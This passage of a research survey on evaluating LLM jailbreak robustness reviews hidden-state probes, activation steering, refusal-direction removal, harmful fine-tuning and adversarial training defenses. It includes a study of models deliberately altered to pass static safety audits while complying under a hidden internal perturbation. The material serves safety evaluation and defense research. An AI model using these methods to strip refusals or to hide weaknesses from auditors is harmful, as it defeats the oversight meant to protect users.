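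This makes some sense if the model refuses the requests whose harm is easiest to detect. Those requests get high scores and their attacks fail, while the requests that get through have a weaker signal. Luo and colleagues treat a similar explanation as a hypothesis because their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

The reversal has practical drawbacks. Luo and colleagues set a filter's threshold to block about 5% of harmless requests. The filter blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. As a result, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 27% before filtering to 35% among those that passed the filter. The filter still prevented four harmful responses, but the model would have refused most of the blocked attacks anyway.

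Scores based on other signals, including the token scores for refusal, showed the same reversal, though its strength varied by model and attack. Scores computed on Mistral predicted its own outcomes with an AUROC of 0.470, close to guessing, but Mistral already complied with 68% of the plain harmful requests. On Llama, the AUROC was 0.19 for GCG and 0.48 for an attack that fills the prompt with many examples of compliance. Luo and colleagues compared 23 combinations of score, model, attack and judge. The confidence interval was entirely below 0.5 in 12 of them and entirely above it in none. But the combinations share the same pool of requests, so these results are far from independent, and the judges often disagreed.

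A harmfulness score that rises across checkpoints isn't evidence of jailbreak robustness, because safety fine-tuning could raise the score mainly on requests the model already refuses, with no effect on the attacks that work.

Internal measures need harmless controls as much as refusal rates do. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, the harmfulness score had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. When they encoded the harmless prompts too, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, because the score had been detecting the encoding.

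A probe can predict attack success better if it is trained on the outcomes themselves. Luo and colleagues trained a second score on the same internal features to predict which attacks would succeed. It reached an AUROC of 0.930 on held-out requests, 0.875 on an unseen type of wrapper, and 0.725 on WildJailbreak, which was tested separately. The features therefore contained information about attack success that the score trained on harmfulness didn't capture.

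Probes trained to predict whether a jailbreak will succeed are less reliable on attacks that work differently from those in their training data. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained such probes on the hidden state of the last prompt token. On balanced data from attack methods seen in training, where guessing would be 50% accurate, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of five models and at least 70% accurate for the other two.

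Kirch and colleagues then held each of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on it. Accuracy often fell below the guessing rate, and few probes stayed above 80%. Transfer was consistently better for Ministral, which the researchers describe as having no safety fine-tuning. More flexible, non-linear probes didn't fix the poor transfer.

Luo and colleagues' wrappers were all templates around the same set of requests, which may be why their probe transferred better. Either way, a probe trained on known attacks has the same limitation as a fixed attack set, because a new attack may work through features that the probe did not learn to use.

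### The case for evaluating models from hidden states

The best argument for internal evaluation is that it takes less computation. A conventional red-teaming test, which simulates attackers, may need one model to write attacks, another to respond and a third to judge, for thousands of conversations. *N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes running recorded conversations through the tested model and reading its hidden states just before each reply, without generating any text.

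Their method first finds the directions in which hidden states vary during harmless conversations. It then measures the angle at which each step of another conversation moves away from that normal range. If the angles are distributed very differently in jailbreak conversations than in harmless ones, the model is separating the two internally. Lin and colleagues similarly compare jailbreak conversations with copies in which every reply is an ideal refusal, and combine the results into one safety score.

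Across more than 40 models and 20 red-teaming strategies, the score ranked models much as conventional tests did. Agreement weakened slightly as more models were added but remained statistically significant. Lin and colleagues report that the score required less than 1% of the tokens and running time of conventional testing.

That saving depends partly on what N-GLARE counts. It treats each pass over a recorded conversation as one token, however long the conversation is. The conventional test also has to create new attacks, while N-GLARE reuses old ones. A developer who replayed old attacks and judged the responses would get some of the same saving. N-GLARE's attacks also have the usual weakness of a fixed set.

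Lin and colleagues also tested whether the internal score changes before the rates do. They fine-tuned variants of one model with direct preference optimisation, to add safety in some runs and remove it in others. About 76% of the runs that removed safety showed a lag between the internal score and the rates.

Results were more mixed in the runs that added safety. The comparison between jailbreaks and ideal refusals changed before the refusal rate did in 74% of runs, by a median of 4.4 steps. The comparison between jailbreaks and harmless conversations did so in 64%, by a median of 1.4 steps. The first comparison did not consistently change before the unsafe rate did. It changed earlier in 45% of runs and later in 48%.

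Lin and colleagues call the score a robust early-warning signal. For safety fine-tuning, their results support only a short lead over the refusal rate and none over the unsafe rate. They also counted which curve moved first, which is an easier test than checking whether the score crossed an alarm level fixed in advance.

A score that takes little compute could still help a developer choose which of several hundred checkpoints to test with an adaptive attack. The developer should also attack a few checkpoints that score as safe, because otherwise nobody would find out when the score is wrong.

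## Perturbing the model to test whether its refusals hold

The two rates and the hidden-state readings are all measured on the unperturbed model, so they don't show how small a change would make it comply.

Suppose a model refuses whenever this score is above zero:

refusal score = 5 − k × push

The push is how far someone shifts the model's hidden states in one direction, and k is how strongly the model reacts to it. With no push, models with k = 1 and k = 10 both score 5, so they look equally safe. A push of 1 lowers the first model's score to 4 and the second's to −5, and only the second complies. A tester can't determine k by observing the models without a push.

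Attack prompts also perturb a model, but nobody can try them all, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the worst behaviour a prompt search finds is only a lower limit on the worst the model can do. They propose also attacking the weights and hidden states directly, much as engineers test a building under loads heavier than it should ever carry.

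### Kinds of intervention

The first kind adds a small change, δ, to the hidden states at one layer:

new hidden state = old hidden state + δ, where the length of δ is at most ε

The limit ε matters because a large enough change can make a model write almost anything. Testers usually set it as a share of the hidden state's typical length, so a 6% limit on a hidden state of length 50 allows a change of length 3. To find the most damaging change δ, they use projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves δ in the direction that makes a compliant opening more probable and shrinks it if it exceeds the limit.

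A matched random control perturbs the model in a random direction by the same amount as the targeted change. If the targeted change produces harmful answers on 60% of prompts and the random one on 5%, the model has a weakness in particular directions. If both reach 60%, the model is fragile in general or already gave harmful answers before any change.

Random directions are a weak control, though, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, while a direction for an unrelated trait may not be. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness", and attack success on harmful requests rose from 4% to 42%. The damage from this kind of steering correlated with the steering direction's overlap with the refusal direction, and removing the overlap reduced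 the damage. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites a study in which removing the overlap did not fully restore safety. A tester who wants to show that a direction is specific to harm should therefore compare it with other meaningful directions as well as random ones.

Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, without a separate search for each one. A related test removes the refusal direction. Surprisingly, this can make a model refuse more, as Lan and colleagues found with late R2D2 checkpoints. Testers should check that the altered model still writes sensible answers, because a broken model also gives no harmful help.

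In the last kind of intervention, testers train the model on harmful answers and count the steps until it complies with most harmful requests. This count is more informative than the final result, since enough harmful training makes any small open model comply.

### Models built to pass the static tests

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) define the audit gap as the difference between the safety that observing a model can certify and the weakness that perturbing it reveals. To prove that such a gap can exist, they trained altered copies of three small chat models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B) to refuse as usual but comply when a small, fixed change was made at one middle layer. They also trained an openly harmful copy of each model for reference.

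Within each family, the base and altered models faced the same prompts, judges and limits on the size of each change.

| Test | Gemma: base | Gemma: altered | Llama: base | Llama: altered | Qwen: base | Qwen: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 13% | 5% |
| Probe's score gap between harmful answers and refusals | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
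| Harmful answers after a targeted change | 3% | 54% | 9% | 86% | 48% | 82% |
| Harmful answers after a random change | 1% | 0% | 5% | 1% | 12% | 7% |
| Harmful answers after steering | 0% | 96% | 8% | 83% | 17% | 88% |
| Steps of harmful training to 80% compliance (average) | 10 | 5 | 16.7 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

The first two rows come from static tests, which only observe the model. On direct requests, the altered models looked at least as safe as their bases. They also answered nearly all harmless requests, as the bases did.

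The probe also led to the same conclusion about both versions, but its task was easy. Jiang and colleagues trained it on each base model to tell refusals from harmful answers, using hidden states averaged over the response. A model can pass that test if it processes refusals and harmful answers differently, even if it is close to switching from one to the other.

The hidden states in the middle layers would have given cause for alarm. At the last token of the prompt, the altered models' states there were about 98% to 99% of the way from the base model's average to the harmful model's. By the last layer they had moved most of the way back. An ordinary auditor couldn't have taken this measurement, because it requires a harmful copy of the model for comparison. Still, the experiment shows only that one reasonable probe missed the weakness, and a different probe might detect it.

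The targeted change is the most convincing of the interventions. The attack could make a change as large as the one used in construction, but it had to find a direction without being given the original one. It still drew harmful answers from the altered models on 54% to 86% of 100 prompts, compared with 3% to 48% for the base models. Random changes of the same size drew harmful answers on at most 12% of prompts. The contrast is weakest for Qwen because the attack also drew harmful answers from its base model on almost half the prompts.

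Steering produced an even larger difference, but it's weaker evidence. Both the steering direction and the change that the altered models had learned to obey came from comparing the harmful and base models. The steering test also used only 24 prompts.

Another experiment copied hidden states from the altered models into the unmodified base models as these processed a prompt. The base models then gave harmful answers to 17% of prompts for Gemma, 55% for Llama and 43% for Qwen, compared with 0%, 2% and 13% when they received their own hidden states. The altered models' hidden states were therefore enough to produce some of the harmful behaviour without changing the base models' weights.

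In the training test, Jiang and colleagues checked compliance every five steps, so the altered models may have broken before step 5. The harmful examples came from different rows of the same collection used to build the altered models, which may have made those models break sooner. With an unrelated set of examples, the altered models still broke before their bases, but by a smaller margin. The altered Gemma took 13.3 steps on average and its base 20, the altered Llama 5 and its base 11.7, and the altered Qwen 5 and its base 18.3.

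### The Latent Vulnerability Score

An attack success rate shows how often a change of a given size works. The Latent Vulnerability Score instead measures how much safety a model loses relative to the size of the change:

score = drop in harmlessness / (log(1 + length of the change) + 0.0001)

A separate scoring model rates how harmless each response is before and after the change. If the response becomes more harmless, the drop counts as zero. The small constant prevents division by zero. A model's overall score is the median over all prompts.

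Suppose a change of length 9 lowers a response's harmlessness from 2.0 to 0.5. The score is the drop of 1.5 divided by log(10), which is about 2.30, so it comes to 0.65. If the same change lowers the harmlessness of another model's response only from 2.0 to 1.6, the score is 0.17.

The logarithm makes the score less sensitive to the size of the change. If the first model needed a change eleven times as long, of length 99, for the same drop, its score would only halve, to 0.33.

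When the change was kept small, the altered Gemma scored 0.56, compared with 0.22 for its base model. Llama scored 0.71, compared with 0.23, and Qwen scored 0.22, compared with 0.08. The altered models' scores were 2.5 to 3.1 times as high, but a prompt-by-prompt comparison showed a reliable difference only for Gemma and Llama.

A low score means little unless the tester also knows the unsafe rate, because an openly harmful model has no safety left to lose and also scores near zero. Scores aren't comparable between model families, whose hidden states differ in scale. They can also be very large at the first layer (25.4 for the altered Llama), which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the scale of the input rather than to the weakness they built in.

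### Looking for the gap in released models

Tests on models built to have a weakness can't measure how often ordinary safety fine-tuning produces one. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran similar tests on four released safety-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and on Dolphin, whose makers had removed its safety training. They had no harmful copies of these models, so they steered each model away from refusal along its own refusal direction.

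| Harmful answers on 60 prompts | No change | Targeted change | Random change | Steering | Random steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B-RR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin (safety removed) | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

Only Qwen2.5-7B showed a clear difference between targeted and random directions, and only under steering. It complied with 16 prompts when steered in the targeted direction and 8 when steered in a random one. Eight prompts succeeded only with the targeted direction and none only with the random one, a split that would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.008. At twice the strength, the split was 11 to 0, which has a chance probability of about 0.001. This second result is hard to explain by chance, even allowing for the 16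 comparisons on the safety-trained models. However, each model had only one random direction as a control.

The survey found no weakness like the one in the altered models, so it provides no evidence that large audit gaps are common. With 60 prompts per model, it could easily have missed a small gap.

The near-zero results don't mean that these models are hard to break from the inside. Steering moved Llama-3-8B's hidden states by only 6% of their normal length. In separate tests on the same model, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.5% attack success after removing the refusal direction completely. A tester needs to state the size of an intervention for the same reason they need to state the number of attempts in a prompt attack.

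Llama-3-8B-RR gave no harmful answers in any column. It was trained with the Circuit Breakers method, which Nasr and colleagues broke 100% of the time with an adaptive prompt attack. A model that passes a small perturbation test can therefore still be vulnerable to prompt attacks.

### When only the developer can reach the inside

Someone who uses a model through a chat window or an API can't add a vector to its hidden states. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that prompts alone could exploit the weakness they built in, and Xie and colleagues call attacks on hidden states unrealistically strong for models accessed this way. The developer can also screen the inputs and outputs of such models.

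An internal weakness may still make a prompt attack easier. Jiang and colleagues ran GCG on 25 harmful requests against the base and altered Llama models. The attack succeeded on 16% of requests for the base model and 52% for the altered one. Among searches that reached their target opening, the median number of steps was 166 on the base model and 21 on the altered one. GCG needs the model's weights to find a suffix, but the suffix itself is ordinary text.

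This experiment also weakens the case for intervention a little. A standard adaptive prompt attack distinguished the two Llama models, so it would have warned a developer without perturbing the hidden states. The static jailbreak test, which had only 15 prompts, succeeded 0 times against the base Llama and 5 times against the altered one. That difference could be chance, and it went the other way for Gemma.

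Che and colleagues tested more directly whether the success of attacks on a model's internals predicts the success of prompt attacks. Most of their evidence comes from 65 versions of Llama-3-8B, nearly all of them checkpoints from training meant to erase dangerous biological knowledge. On 64 of the 65, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks, and on 60 it did at least as well as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute. The fine-tuning attacks therefore rarely underestimated how much knowledge prompts could recover.

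The evidence on refusals is more limited because it comes from attacks on only nine models, eight that developers had trained to refuse and one trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning attacks again tended to outperform prompt attacks, but there were too few models to establish whether those most vulnerable to tampering were also the most vulnerable to prompt attacks.

A business may also change the internals of a model it deploys by adding steering for a harmless reason. *Steering Externalities* (2026) tested steering that made models more compliant and steering that made them answer in JSON, a data format. Both lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts in every model tested, though JSON steering had a smaller effect. In such cases, the model's weakness to internal changes matters even if users can only send it prompts.

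The argument for perturbing a model is much simpler when its weights are open. Anyone who downloads the model can steer it, remove a direction from its activations or fine-tune it, all without the developer's external filters. A refusal rate measured on the original weights describes only one version of a model that others can change. The number of harmful fine-tuning steps the model withstands is much closer to what the developer needs to know. The same is true for a closed model if customers can fine-tune it or its weights might leak.

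### Training under perturbation

Some safety fine-tuning perturbs the hidden states during training, so that the model learns to refuse even while someone is pushing it towards compliance.

Latent adversarial training searches for the worst small change to the hidden states at each training step, then trains the model to refuse despite it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses changes that push the model toward a particular harmful answer and applies them at four layers. On Llama-3-8B, it combines this with a similar method that perturbs the input token vectors.

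| Attack on Llama-3-8B | Before | Plain refusal training | Refusal training with both perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

Plain refusal training made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, but adding the perturbations made it less vulnerable than it was before refusal training. Prefilling remained the most successful of the three attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues also found working jailbreaks by hand. The measured success rates may be too high, since in some cases they estimate that most of the responses their judge flagged were harmless.

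Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) avoids the computation the search requires by removing the refusal direction instead. It recomputes the direction every four steps as the model changes. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) compares ReFAT with other methods on Llama-3-8B, averaging attack success over three judges.

| Further training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed |
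|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| Plain refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

ReFAT's advantage was largest on the intervention it trains against, and R2D2 showed the same pattern with GCG. Latent adversarial training did better against GCG, but removing the refusal direction still broke the model almost as easily as before. The prompts that still broke the ReFAT model often led it to respond in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied instructions.

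DeepRefusal, from Xie and colleagues, removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens during fine-tuning. It also trains on examples in which the response starts out harmful and the model has to switch to refusing. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of attacks that remove the refusal direction fell from 92.5% to 0.2%, and that of prefilling attacks fell from 86.8% to 0.4%.

The method worked less consistently in other cases. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, still succeeded against Mistral-7B on 73.5% of requests. Removing Llama-2-7B's refusal direction still succeeded 36.9% of the time.

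Xie and colleagues also trained a version without the harmful openings. Removing its refusal direction never jailbroke it, but prefilling did 83.7% of the time. A model can therefore resist one intervention every time and still be vulnerable to a simple attack that works differently.

More perturbation during training made Llama-3-8B more robust, but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. In this comparison, a higher setting means that training removed the direction more often:

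| Setting | Attack success, refusal direction removed | Attack success, GCG | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 50% | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 22% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 2% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 2% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0% | 49.5% |

Raising the setting from 0.5 to 1 gained almost nothing against these two attacks and raised over-refusal by 21 percentage points. Perturbation tests, like refusal rates, need harmless prompts to detect over-refusal.

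A newer comparison is less favourable to all these methods. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, trained three models with latent adversarial training, ReFAT, DeepRefusal and a fourth method, and scored the responses from 0 to 100 with StrongREJECT. On Qwen2.5-7B, the four methods cut the average score under GCG from 49.9 to between 4.0 and 6.9, but under CodeChameleon, another attack that uses code, only from 23.3 to between 18.9 and 20.2. They also raised refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts from 5.6% to between 15.4% and 21.5%.

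Chen and colleagues think the earlier methods train models against too narrow a range of harmful behaviour. Their method learns many directions that perturb the model in different ways. On Qwen, it lowered the CodeChameleon score to 6.3, and the model refused 12.5% of harmless prompts. On Mistral, it caused more refusals of harmless prompts than three of the four earlier methods.

The tester's choice of direction can also change which training method looks best. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B. With each version's own refusal direction removed, the one with latent adversarial training refused 17% of harmful requests, the original 20%, and one trained with changes to the input vectors 38%. But when the original model's direction was removed from all three, the version with latent adversarial training was the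 most robust. Reusing an old direction on a new checkpoint is like reusing a fixed attack set, so a tester should also compute a new direction for each checkpoint.

These results provide little evidence about whether refusals hold after further harmful training. Xie and colleagues exclude such training from their study. Che and colleagues tested eight models trained to refuse, including one trained with Sheshadri and colleagues' method, and all eight were vulnerable to tampering.

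### What each test costs

| Test | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steering or removing a direction | Hidden states, and the ability to change them | A few hundred prompts to find the direction, then one judged response per test prompt |
| Targeted change with a random control | Weights and gradients | A short search for every prompt, then two judged responses |
| Steps of harmful training | Weights, or a service that fine-tunes the model | A set of harmful answers, several training runs, and judged responses at every checkpoint |

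Jiang and colleagues' main attack used 100 prompts with 16 search steps each. At that size, the targeted change takes about 1,600 forward and backward passes per model, plus 200 judged responses when the random control is included. Their training test used 60 prompts every five steps, so following a run from the start to step 25, where the last of the base models broke, takes 360 judged responses, or 1,080 for three random seeds. This is little enough compute for a developer to repeat the tests at several checkpoints of a small model, though a very large model would need far more per step.

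Training against perturbations can take little compute too. Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT uses 1.5 forward passes for each one in ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 2,566 for R2D2. DeepRefusal training took about 45 minutes on one GPU.

Access is a bigger obstacle than cost for outside evaluators. They can run all of these tests on an open-weight model, but for a closed model, the developer must either give them access to the model's internals or run the tests for them.
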